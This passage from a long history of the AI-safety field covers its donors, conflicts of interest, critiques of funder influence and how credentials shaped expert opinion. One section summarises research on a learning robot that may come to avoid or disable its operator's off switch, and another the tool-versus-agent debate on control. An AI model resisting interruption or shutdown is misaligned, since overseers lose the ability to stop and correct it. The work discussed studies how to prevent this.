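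The grants covered a broad range of subjects. Stuart Russell at Berkeley and others received money for teaching machines what people want, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon for making AI systems explain their decisions, and Michael Webb of Stanford for work on AI and the economy. MIRI also received a grant. FHI and CSER shared £1m for technical and policy research, and Oxford University publicised the grant in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

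Musk required FLI to spend exactly $2m in each of three years, but some applicants wanted only a year or two of support. A $100,000 grant to a one-year project used up money from the first year and left the same amount idle in each of the next two. Open Philanthropy solved this by adding $1,186,000 without the restriction. Howie Lempel, its officer for global catastrophic risks, also helped to rearrange the budgets of about ten projects.

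Open Philanthropy influenced the competition before it had promised any money. Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won awards. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), those four would probably have failed in the first round without him. About eight winners, possibly including some of those four, had been below the cut-off until Open Philanthropy added its money. Open Philanthropy supplied about 16 per cent of the total but may have decided as many as 12 of the 37 awards.

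FLI ran the grant competition with volunteers and on a short timetable, and the process suffered. Open Philanthropy complained that FLI's first estimate of the number of strong proposals had been too high, and pointed out that FLI had an incentive to impress a possible donor. Reviewers had suggested that requests under $100,000 would do better. FLI also limited university overheads to 15 per cent, and some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their employers. Several strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets were one reason, and that this helped explain why the winners included so little deep learning, by then the most active part of AI.

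Nearly two years later, Open Philanthropy thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and it would have considered funding nine more itself. It was less impressed by six policy and strategy projects, and thought that eight grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism who might well have done similar work anyway. Two more had gone to the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme. So about ten of the 37 awards went to recipients in or close to the existing community, and most of the others brought in academics from outside it. One of the smaller awards, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, which had also just received $8,700 from FHI (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

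Grantees reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and took part in or organised 87 workshops. Those numbers don't measure how much of the research was new. Open Philanthropy had grown more worried that academics were applying the label "AI safety" to work they would have done anyway. It was also surprised that many projects cost only about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student. A competition with many small awards could introduce professors to the subject without being able to pay many of them to change fields.

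### How concentrated was the money?

The field was small enough in 2010 that its funding can be roughly estimated from two sources. The Singularity Institute received $756,000 in gifts that year. FHI's first grant from the Martin School, with its extensions, came to £1.30m over seven years, or about $290,000 a year at the 2010 exchange rate. The two sums total about $1.04m.

Farquhar's estimate of $6.56m can serve as the total for 2016. He assumed that universities would spend 37 per cent of FLI's awards that year. If that applied to the whole $7.19m, they spent $2.66m, of which Musk's share was $2.22m. But the FLI awards listed separately in Farquhar's spreadsheet account for only about $1.7m, partly because he left out work he did not consider AI safety. Musk's share would then be $1.42m.

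Open Philanthropy contributed the rest of the FLI money, between $0.28m and $0.44m. In August 2016 it also made a one-year grant of $500,000 to MIRI and a five-year grant to CHAI worth $1.11m a year. Five months of funding from these two grants comes to another $0.67m.

| Year | Donor | Estimated money | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | James Martin's gift | $0.29m | 28% |
| 2010 | Thiel | $0.25m | 24% |
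| 2016 | Musk | $1.42m to $2.22m | 22 to 34% |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $0.95m to $1.11m | 14 to 17% |

Two donors supplied about half the money in 2010 and between 36 and 51 per cent in 2016. The 2010 shares are somewhat too high because FHI had other income. Open Philanthropy's shares for 2016 are probably too high as well, since a new centre like CHAI rarely spends evenly from its first month. The field grew sixfold between 2010 and 2016 without becoming much less dependent on its two largest donors, though neither of the top two in 2010 was among the top two in 2016.

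### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, $30m over three years. Its other awards that year to MIRI, FHI, BERI and FLI came to about $6.3m. The $10m a year for OpenAI was more than Farquhar had forecast for the entire field.

When OpenAI asked for money for safety research, Open Philanthropy responded with a much larger proposal, under which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with another director. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy received no shares and expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. Its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a leading AI laboratory would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on risk.

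At the end of the grant page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to the organisation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Readers therefore knew about the relationships from the start, but not how Open Philanthropy had handled them. It had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading laboratories "based in large part" on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked for OpenAI, and it had consulted its technical advisers about the grant. On the page, which OpenAI's staff had reviewed before publication, Open Philanthropy did not name the advisers it had consulted or explain whether Karnofsky had stepped back from the decision to fund a partnership in which he would play the main part. Outsiders therefore could not verify that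 the judgement was independent. This does not prove favouritism, because OpenAI was an obvious choice for anyone who believed that leading laboratories would matter most.

From August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationships between its staff and grantees, and it removed most of the older disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives the privacy of staff and grantees as one reason. Staff still have to disclose relationships internally. Under a later policy, lawyers review each investigator's list of close ties at least once a year, and Open Philanthropy may then bring in an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the grant. These safeguards are stronger than public disclosures if staff follow them, but only people inside the organisation can check whether they do.

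Some critics have blamed the grant for helping to create the company that later set off a commercial race in AI. A participant in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had reviewed messages from the period and talked to Karnofsky, put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". That is surely right, because OpenAI already existed. The participant thought it more likely that, without the grant, OpenAI would have raised money and set up its for-profit arm sooner. The board seat's effect is harder to judge because its main purpose was private influence.

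### Moves between funders, grantees and companies

The people in the OpenAI disclosure were not the only ones with several roles.

| Person | Earlier role | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Luke Muehlhauser | Executive director of MIRI until 2015 | Researcher at Open Philanthropy |
| Daniel Dewey | Researcher at FHI; helped FLI to run its 2015 competition | Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk by April 2017 |
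| Paul Christiano | Winner of an FLI award in 2015 | OpenAI researcher and Open Philanthropy adviser by March 2017 |
| Dario Amodei | Open Philanthropy adviser and FLI reviewer in 2015 | OpenAI researcher, then co-founder of Anthropic |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Open Philanthropy adviser; ran a 2016 workshop with FLI money | Berkeley professor whose laboratory received $2.6m from Open Philanthropy for computing |

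Farquhar noticed that other researchers left MIRI, FHI and FLI for DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies could offer large computers and permanent jobs, which must have made the choice easy for a young FHI researcher on a two- or three-year contract.

Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124m, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Tallinn and Moskovitz were then both among the largest donors to AI risk organisations and part-owners of a company building advanced AI. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to a note Coefficient Giving has placed above his old articles. He later joined Anthropic.

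In a field of a few dozen people, most of those qualified to judge a proposal knew the applicant. A funder that excluded everyone with a connection would have had to rely on reviewers who knew little about the subject. MIRI's experience also counts against the suspicion that personal ties were enough to win generous funding. Its former director was working for Open Philanthropy when the funder kept its first grant to MIRI small and published its doubts about the research. In 2016, Open Philanthropy worried that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended.

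When people move repeatedly among the same organisations, they can spread the same assumptions even if nobody shows favouritism. Open Philanthropy came close to admitting this when it gave FLI $100,000 in 2016. It thought FLI could probably raise the money elsewhere, but was not very concerned because it expected the other donors to "have similar values and priorities to us".

### The charge that donors narrow research

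Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER made the best-known case against this arrangement in December 2021. They argued that what they called the techno-utopian approach dominated the study of existential risk. This approach combines the beliefs that people should use technology to become something better than human, that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. On this view, a civilisation that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, because it would have wasted its potential.

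Cremer and Kemp thought that few people would accept this, and that a field claiming to protect everybody should not rest on it. They also believed that it distorted research by leading scholars to concentrate on a few dramatic hazards and neglect how ordinary disasters combine. In their view, scholars seldom asked how governments might stop a dangerous technology, because they assumed that somebody would build it anyway. As evidence of its dominance, Cremer and Kemp noted that two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them, while one of the few papers to offer a different framework had 24. Age explains some of that gap, since Bostrom's papers dated from 2002 and 2013 and the other from 2018.

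The paper has surprisingly little about money. It lists the main donors in a footnote and remarks that the outlook "appears to resonate with key funders", giving Karnofsky's essays as the example. Donors could have shaped the field, but donors and researchers may also share an outlook because they read the same books.

Cremer made the stronger accusation in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021), a forum post published with the paper. She wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication, mostly because they feared it would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper by version 28. She and Kemp said they had lost collaborators and mentors over it. Other members of the movement thanked them privately but did not want to be named. Cremer wanted the movement to break up its large funding bodies, pay for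 criticism and protect whistle-blowers.

Cremer widened her argument after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor. *How effective altruists ignored risk* (Cremer, 2023) described existential risk as a field that effective altruists had "funded, populated, and driven". Cremer objected to donors using their money to carry the movement's ideas into universities and journalism while bypassing rules meant to limit favouritism. One person who had contacted her compared the movement to "a weird ideological cartel", a line that readers picked out in the forum discussion of the article.

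Other academics have found similar gaps. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018) argued that researchers treated superintelligence as a technical problem and left out the economy in which companies would build it. Even if machines did exactly what their owners wanted, he argued, companies would still compete to grow, and those that cut wages, dividends and taxes furthest would keep more earnings and outgrow the rest. Eventually even rich shareholders might lose out. Few organisations in the field studied the effects of such competition before 2017. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) goes further, arguing that effective altruism attracts rich donors because it leaves existing economic institutions alone. Her argument fits the record of who gave, but it doesn't show that anyone dropped a project to please donors.

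### The replies, and the evidence for them

Funders answered Cremer within days. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, apologised for what she had gone through and offered to find money for critics. The head of EA Funds, a grant-maker, made a similar offer. Someone replied on Open Philanthropy's behalf that whoever had predicted trouble with funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". Such promises are easy to give, but they make later retaliation more embarrassing.

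Cremer's own evidence partly supports them. In the same discussion she agreed that she had not seen enough to justify the senior scholars' fears, and said that her dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. She was concerned that people lower down, with power over junior researchers' jobs, acted as if the funder would punish criticism. Open Philanthropy was FHI's main funder and was paying for its research scholars. Cremer was one of those scholars, so Open Philanthropy's money probably helped support her while she was writing. Kemp's employer, CSER, had no grants from Open Philanthropy.

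Self-censorship is difficult to measure because nobody can count the papers people decided not to write. Cremer and Kemp did not name the senior scholars, so no one else can question them. But Cremer and Kemp used their own names, had something to lose, and reported direct conversations. Some replies to Cremer's post also made the fear easier to understand. One reader argued that funders had a responsibility to limit the spread of harmful wrong arguments. Several others objected, and one called that idea "dictatorial".

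Defenders also point out that the early organisations had few alternatives, which was largely true before 2015. Open Philanthropy described FLI's competition as the first to seek mainstream academic work on AI safety. By the end of 2015, though, the Leverhulme, Templeton and European grants had shown that traditional charities and public bodies would support academics who defined the subject broadly, but MIRI could not easily obtain such money.

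Private money may have helped bring in some public money. The US National Science Foundation consulted Russell about a call for proposals after seeing FLI's open letter, and he persuaded it to include language similar to the letter's. Open Philanthropy could not tell whether the grant competition had also contributed.

FHI offers the best evidence that a dominant donor can widen what researchers do. When it depended on several funders, its staff wrote about human enhancement and insurance models to cover their costs. Having many funders can restrict researchers if each one wants a different project. Open Philanthropy's general support in 2017 let FHI's staff choose their own subjects, though this freedom depended on the donor continuing to like FHI's choices.

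Grantees have also disagreed with their donors in public. MIRI now campaigns against building superintelligence, yet in 2026 it received $10m from Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. FLI has become less dependent on the older donors. Open Philanthropy's database lists five grants to FLI between 2015 and 2019, worth $1.7m in total, but in 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665m.

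Open Philanthropy took the risk of dependence seriously. In a footnote to the OpenAI grant, it explained that an organisation with one main funder may become "accountable primarily to us", and the funder must then choose between giving advice that nobody else balances and leaving the organisation with almost no oversight. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget, but said this was "less true of other grantees in this space".

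### FTX

For most of 2022, the field seemed likely to have another very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February, and by August it had awarded about $32m to AI safety projects. FTX went bankrupt in November, and Bankman-Fried was arrested the next month, accused of defrauding customers who were owed about $8bn. In February 2023, recipients were asked to return their gifts or risk losing them in the bankruptcy proceedings, according to the New Statesman (2023).

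The older organisations avoided the worst of this. Most of the fund's larger AI awards went to newer projects, including $5m to Ought, a company making research software. AI Impacts was an exception among the groups that FLI had supported in 2015, receiving $250,000 for a survey of AI researchers. MIRI's total income in 2022 was $1.91m, too little to include a gift on the scale of the fund's largest, and Oxford's ban on fundraising had already stopped FHI from accepting much. The harm to the older organisations came instead from the movement's damaged reputation and the loss of a potential funder.

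In September 2022 a pseudonymous critic, Sven Rone, warned that reliance on Bankman-Fried created conflicts of interest and that an attack on his image could damage effective altruism. Carmichael (2023) quotes this passage in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*. MacAskill, who had offered to fund critics less than a year before, admitted after the collapse that he had not listened to warnings that people might misuse his ideas.

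### Concentration in 2025 and 2026

Funding for the field has grown a lot and is probably no less concentrated than before. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $351m in 2025, which was 62 per cent of the $566m in Manifund's directory. For 2026, its $1bn would be at least 54 per cent of an expected $1.85bn. Coefficient and Manifund may define the field differently. Manifund's total also counts some money twice, which makes the true share higher. In a narrower count for 2024, Open Philanthropy gave about $64m of $111m, or 57 per cent.

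OpenAI's charitable arm, the OpenAI Foundation, could reduce this dependence on Coefficient Giving if it starts funding AI risk research on a large scale. It owns 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth roughly $130bn on paper, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. One early round of grants, worth $40.5m, went to charities working on civic engagement and job training. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called that "an embarrassingly small amount of money". AI risk organisations that took its grants would be taking money whose value rises and falls with an AI company's share price.

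## Did credentials and affiliations change how researchers judged the work?

Holden Karnofsky was one of the field's most thorough critics before he ran its largest funder. He interviewed the Singularity Institute's staff for GiveWell in February 2011 and posted a long assessment on LessWrong in May 2012. Because he was a charity evaluator, not an AI researcher, he paid close attention to what better-qualified people thought of the institute.

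### The 2011 interview

In the interview, Karnofsky agreed with the institute that a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals could destroy humanity and that building a safe one first would do enormous good. He suspected that the institute's work would not help, but gave this intuition little weight because he knew so little about AI research. He was more troubled that the famous people who ought to know mostly ignored the institute, and that the best-placed people he knew personally disagreed with it for the same reasons he did. Many impressive people had spoken at the Singularity Summit, but few had endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out.

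The staff named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn had spent several days searching the Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, without finding anyone. Both men were donors known for their work in internet companies, so neither was the kind of expert Karnofsky had asked about, but Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might change his mind.

Karnofsky also wanted achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as patents, publications or commercial products. The institute's publications were in philosophy, and he doubted their relevance. The staff said they were trying to publish in academic journals, partly for the prestige. They were less willing to pursue patents or products, because an advance in general AI might help somebody else build a dangerous machine first. Karnofsky suggested harmless applications such as translation software. Their reluctance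 made sense given what they believed, but it left people who did not already trust them with very little to check.

### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

Karnofsky's post of May 2012 dealt first with the institute's arguments and then with the institute itself. The institute wanted a theory of how to give a superintelligent machine Friendly goals before anyone built one. Karnofsky thought that switching on such a machine would be extremely dangerous even if 100 of the best-qualified people had checked a formal proof of its safety, and he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. Cryptographers still find mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice, and the designers of the first superintelligence would have no chance to experiment.

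Karnofsky preferred what he called a tool to an agent. A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky saw no reason why a very intelligent program could not stop after displaying its answer, and he complained that the institute had published almost nothing about this possibility. He argued that the institute might even be increasing the danger by encouraging people to build Friendly agents.

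He also thought the institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions. People might first develop specialised AI that changed the world so much that any theory from 2012 would be useless. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation would have applied even if its arguments were right. He had watched Thiel and Ray Kurzweil speak at the Summit, and both seemed to him to disagree with the institute they supported. The institute published little for the size of its staff, who spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. They seemed to think they reasoned better than other people, but they had not tested this by attempting anything that outsiders would find impressive. Karnofsky feared that they therefore blamed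 poor reasoning when critics disagreed with them, and hired people who already shared their views. He also mentioned the 2009 theft.

These two sets of objections were connected. Karnofsky later explained, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, that he had taken the lack of endorsements as a sign that computer scientists knew of some strong argument against the institute, and his best guess was that it concerned tools and agents. His view of the institute's standing therefore made him more confident in a technical objection that he felt poorly qualified to judge.

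### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the new executive director, read a draft and largely agreed. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour.

Muehlhauser went further in the comments, saying that the institute had lacked a donor database, proper expense tracking and basic management for years, and that he had found the remedies in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. He did not accept lack of money as the reason. When he phoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, most of them told him that nobody had ever asked for their advice. The advisory board had therefore given the institute little beyond well-known names for years.

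In his June 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Eliezer Yudkowsky focused on tool AI. He had argued in an earlier essay that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think and which information to look for. He now added that no leading AI researcher had proposed tool AI as the answer, so the institute could hardly have been expected to rebut it already. He also argued that a person's approval could not make a superhuman plan safe, since nobody would understand the plan well enough to check it.

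Yudkowsky seems to have been closer to right in this exchange. By 2016 Karnofsky thought that with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, it might be much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Deep learning had also made programs harder to inspect than he had expected. He still saw some potential in tools. Karnofsky's criticisms of MIRI held up better, and he credited it with having acted on some of them.

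### From a textbook to the Puerto Rico letter

Yudkowsky's ideas had reached mainstream computer science once before. The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, appeared in December 2009 and briefly discussed his work on Friendly AI, although he was a self-taught writer with no university post. The passage, which covered the ethics and risks of AI, described his proposal but did not endorse his institute. More than two years later, Karnofsky could still find no impressive endorsements.

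Karnofsky had assumed that machine learning experts had good arguments against worrying about AI risk. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and began meeting people who worked in the field. His friends' colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risk, or reluctant to discuss it in case others thought them unserious, and they did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, because its message was so close to the one MIRI had been promoting "without much success". Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention. Friends in the field told him that many of its points were new to their colleagues, although Yudkowsky had been publishing on the subject for more than a decade. None of the researchers whose criticisms Karnofsky read used his argument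 about tools.

The different reception of such similar arguments is some of the best evidence that credentials mattered. Bostrom was an Oxford professor and Oxford University Press published his book, while Yudkowsky had mostly written blog posts. But Karnofsky also thought Bostrom had stated the case more clearly and carefully. Machine learning had improved rapidly since 2009, and Google bought DeepMind in early 2014, so a book about superintelligence would have seemed more relevant by then, whoever had written it.

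Russell's support addressed Karnofsky's concern about experts more directly. He was a leading computer scientist, and he publicly agreed that giving an advanced machine the right objectives was a real and unsolved problem. Other researchers who disagreed with him could hardly say that he did not understand AI.

At FLI's Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, AI researchers from universities and companies met people from the AI risk organisations. Karnofsky's team had paused its investigation to wait for the conference. What he heard from the conference convinced him that he had been wrong to guess that there were strong hidden counterarguments.

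He was more careful about the open letter that followed, which was broadly worded, and he did not read it as a clear endorsement of *Superintelligence*. The letter did not mention human extinction, so a researcher could sign it while thinking Bostrom's fears absurd. An accompanying research agenda, which Russell wrote with Max Tegmark of FLI and Daniel Dewey of FHI, covered jobs, law and software verification as well as the control of very advanced machines. By early 2015 many AI researchers were willing to put their names beside those of people from FHI and FLI, but the signatures don't show how many had come to share those people's views.

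Karnofsky eventually concluded that no established field was expert in these risks, because they combined technical and social questions that no branch of computer science had reason to study. He could think of nobody who had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. He resolved to be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence against an argument.

### How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI

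In 2016 Karnofsky's organisation tried to judge MIRI's research directly. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months, all from its abstract work on how an ideal reasoner should behave. Four were about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about programs like itself.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, partly to see what an extra researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work by Paul Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI and was now one of four advisers reviewing its research, along with Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah. Each of the four results that MIRI had written up went to two of these advisers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. MIRI had presented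 the remaining result in person and wanted to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Dewey, who had by then joined Open Philanthropy, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's plans.

The reviewers thought most of the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. After a day-long meeting, Open Philanthropy compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

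MIRI had predicted this before the reviews began, telling Open Philanthropy that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If MIRI was right, a bad review revealed little about its research. But any group whose work outsiders find obscure could dismiss bad reviews this way, and the outside reviewer of the Fallenstein and Kumar paper had recognised its quality without long discussions.

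It is hard to know whether MIRI's name affected these opinions. Open Philanthropy withheld the reviewers' names from the public but did not describe any attempt to hide the authors' names from the reviewers. At least one of the four advisers, Christiano, leaned in MIRI's favour. He had thought about the subject longest and tended to be the most optimistic about the research.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5m a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but settled on the one-year grant of $500,000. It funded MIRI despite its reservations because MIRI had worked on the problem when almost nobody else did, and because it thought its own assessment might be mistaken. It also wanted to reward MIRI's early writing on how to give machines the right goals, which went back to 2001, and the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. It chose the sum partly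 as a signal, since it expected to give about as much to its stronger academic grantees.

According to the review, Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made many mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk. It believed that some avoided working on the problem because they feared being associated with MIRI.

With the $3.75m renewal in 2017, Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It had originally planned a thorough reassessment after two years, but said it acted sooner mainly because it had received a very favourable review of MIRI's work on logical induction. It also said that, because it had now made several other grants in the area, a large one to MIRI would no longer look like an unusual endorsement.

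MIRI had presented its work on logical induction in the 2016 review as the unpublished fifth result. Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats each probability as a price in a market where traders bet on the claims. The prices are good enough if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices therefore come to reflect patterns in mathematics, much as a good forecaster's predictions reflect past events.

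Open Philanthropy wrote more about the new reviewer than about the result. The reviewer worked in machine learning, was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the wider field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy and most of its advisers were still sceptical, but it now thought MIRI had a reasonable chance of producing something extremely valuable. Between the two grants, MIRI had finished a better paper and somebody with the right credentials had vouched for it, but MIRI had not gained a university affiliation.

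Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to Russell's centre at Berkeley was worth more than twice as much a year as its grant to MIRI. The funder seems to have relied on Russell's standing and his interest in the problem, without commissioning reviews like those it commissioned of MIRI's work. His credentials were certainly an advantage, but a senior professor's reputation partly reflects decades of papers that other AI researchers have already read, tested and used. MIRI had no such record, so Open Philanthropy had to arrange the scrutiny itself.

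### What an Oxford post could and could not do

Unlike MIRI, FHI was part of a university, and an Oxford post helped its researchers gain access to people. The affiliation was less persuasive to people who built AI for a living, many of whom doubted that the subject contained any real science. FHI belonged to a philosophy faculty, and Karnofsky had already questioned the relevance of the Singularity Institute's philosophy papers. FHI's members therefore began to publish at AI conferences, where specialists would review their work.

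One of the best-known results came from a 2016 paper by FHI's Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. They considered a robot that learns by trial and error and sometimes has to be interrupted by its operator. If each interruption reduces the robot's reward, it may learn to avoid or disable the off switch. Armstrong and Orseau worked out conditions under which interruptions would not affect what the robot learned. They found that one common learning method already met these conditions and that another could meet them with a small change.

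AI researchers could check this mathematics without having an opinion on human extinction. They also could not easily credit it to one institution. Armstrong worked at Oxford, his co-author worked at a leading company, and MIRI counted the paper among its own successes because Armstrong was one of its research associates.

### When did researchers' opinions change?

Several things changed together around 2014, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of a university name.

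| Year | Event | Credentials involved | What else was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Textbook discusses Friendly AI | None for Yudkowsky; Russell and Norvig cited him | Little |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Bostrom's Oxford post and publisher | A clearer statement of the case; rapid progress in deep learning |
| 2015 | Puerto Rico meeting and open letter | Signatories from leading universities and companies | Broad wording; Musk's gift soon afterwards |
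| 2016 | Paper on interruptible robots | Oxford and Google DeepMind | Mathematics that AI researchers could check |
| 2017 | MIRI's larger grant | A respected reviewer; no affiliation for MIRI | A stronger paper; more grants to other groups |

Bostrom had led an Oxford institute for nine years before *Superintelligence* appeared, so his affiliation alone cannot explain why AI researchers started to pay attention in 2014. Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI improved even though MIRI remained outside any university. In both cases, the judgement of people with credentials in AI itself seems to have mattered more than the name of the host institution. Measuring the effect properly would require showing AI researchers the same paper under different names and affiliations, which nobody seems to have done with the early organisations' work.

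In 2012 and 2013, before the book came out, Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups with an interest in AI. About 31 per cent replied, or 170 people, and on average they saw roughly a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. Many had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on general AI, so they were probably more interested in the question than most researchers.

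Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several colleagues, some of them at FHI, ran a broader survey in 2016. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 answered. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent. About half wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, and 12 per cent wanted less. When AI Impacts repeated that question in 2022 and 2023, about 70 per cent wanted more.

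The clearest measured change therefore came after 2016, later than *Superintelligence*, Russell's support and the open letter. These may have had a delayed effect, but AI also improved greatly over the same years. No comparable survey exists from before 2014, so nobody can measure how far the book changed opinion when it appeared. People who worry about AI risk may also have been more willing to answer the surveys.

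Stuart Russell's credentials may have affected the answers to one question in the 2016 survey. In response to an argument about AI risk that was presented as Russell's, 70 per cent of respondents said that it pointed to a problem that was at least moderately important. Some might have rated the problem as less important if the argument had been attributed to Yudkowsky.

Institutions changed more slowly than individual opinions. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still described AI safety as a "nascent research community" despite the support of Russell and Bostrom. By then the main AI conferences regularly hosted workshops on AI safety, but the field had no independent conference.

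### Scholars who studied the community

Researchers in other disciplines later began to study the people in this field as well as their arguments. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued that effective altruists, people worried about existential risk and AI safety researchers had merged into a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. In their view, these activities bring in new members and reinforce the beliefs of existing ones, who then carry those beliefs into companies, universities and government.

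Shazeda Ahmed, who led the study at Princeton, said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that her team began with the list of people and projects the FTX Future Fund supported. Many of these people had studied computer science, mathematics or physics, and they had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*. They often posted research on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it. She has also described professors who used the fund's money to take a term off teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant, without asking about the donor's aims.

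This is a convincing description of how the community recruits. It fits the Singularity Institute's habit of hiring its own readers, although Ahmed's team mainly studied a much later and better-funded field. It does not settle whether the community's beliefs are true, since physicists and economists also read the same books as their colleagues and train their successors. A LessWrong user shared the paper's introduction, but it drew little debate, and one reader complained that the main point was hard to find.

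The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday, whose editors had collected articles about power in AI that other outlets had rejected or that had not found a publisher. Earlier reviewers had objected that some were too negative or generalised too much. The editors told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they had therefore designed a "supportive" process in which contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors' complaint was reasonable if computer scientists were rejecting criticism of their own community. But the process meant that the paper, like the work of the group it criticises, relied on sympathetic readers.

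The same issue included a paper by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres, the former supporter of Bostrom's ideas who found his 1996 email. The paper traces the history of the people and beliefs behind the attempt to build general AI. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their claim that this goal is rooted in the eugenics movement. "TESCREAL" stands for seven overlapping outlooks, from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism, the ethical view that the far future matters enormously. Torres told Hendrix that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had drawn on these ideas, and that the profit motive was at most half the explanation for the race to build general AI.

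Yudkowsky helped connect Thiel with DeepMind, and Bostrom sent his 1996 email to a transhumanist mailing list. These personal connections are real, but it is much less clear whether they amount to a single ideology. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan granted that the label could help outsiders notice assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share. But Brennan objected that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Gebru and Torres also put Yudkowsky in the same group as the investor Marc Andreessen, although Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives.

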